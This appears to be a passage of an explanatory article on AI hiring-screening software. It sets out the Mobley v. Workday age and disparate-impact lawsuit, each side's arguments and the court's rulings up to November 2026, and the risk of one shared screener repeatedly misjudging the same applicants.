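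The problem is worse in public services because there is often no second office to try. If the benefits office's system misreads irregular incomes like the translator's 10% of the time, she has a 10% chance of losing her benefit, even if other offices use systems from different suppliers. She needs an official who can review her case afresh rather than run it through the same software again.

### Mobley v. Workday

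An American lawsuit may be the first broad test of how the law treats shared screening software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and got none of them. *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports his claim that some rejections came within hours.

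The applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They rely on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without good justification. The applicants need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, so part of discrimination law already separates harm from intent.

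The tools at issue compare a CV with a job posting, rate how well an application fits a vacancy, and search for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. The first gives the employer grades such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Workday is an intermediary between a great many applicants and employers, though it is not itself an AI infrastructure provider. More than 11,500 organisations use its software for staffing, payroll or purchasing.

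In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the applicants notify other people aged 40 or over that they could join the age discrimination claim. She applied a lenient standard, roughly whether the allegations were plausible, so she did not find that the software discriminates. More than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026.

Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the applicants asked to sue as a class on the other grounds too, arguing that separate cases would be too expensive and complex. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the arguments in the company's two filings.

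| Issue | What the applicants allege | What Workday says | What the court had decided by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday's part in rejections | Employers hand over part of the decision to its software | Employers make every decision and choose which features to use | The allegation is plausible enough for the case to continue |
| Discrimination | The tools disadvantage applicants by race, sex, age and disability | The tools consider only qualifications, and Workday tests them for bias | No finding |
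| A shared system | The same screening logic operates across employers | Two companies built the tools, and each customer sets them up differently | Similar enough to notify people about the age claim; Workday has asked the judge to reconsider |
| Individual applicants | The software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them | There is no evidence of this for most of those who joined | No finding |

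Creel and Hellman's worry applies less to Workday if most customers switch the tools off or set them up differently, because applicants then face separate screeners rather than the same one repeatedly. In its defence, Workday says that 112 of the employers in the applicants' statements had switched on one of the disputed tools and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants described the same rejections or silence from both groups. This makes repeated rejection weaker evidence of faulty software, since people can fail to get jobs for many reasons. It does not show that the tools treat older applicants fairly, and Workday notes that the data the applicants' expert received did not include ages.

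Applicants have little chance of finding out for themselves. In Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, experts say there have been few such lawsuits partly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI software. The translator never saw her "low" grade, so she could not contest it, and she had no contract with Workday to cancel.

Judge Lin is due to hear both of Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027. If she accepts them, the people who joined the age claim could still sue individually, though few could afford to. If she rejects them, the applicants will still have to prove that the software put them at a disadvantage.
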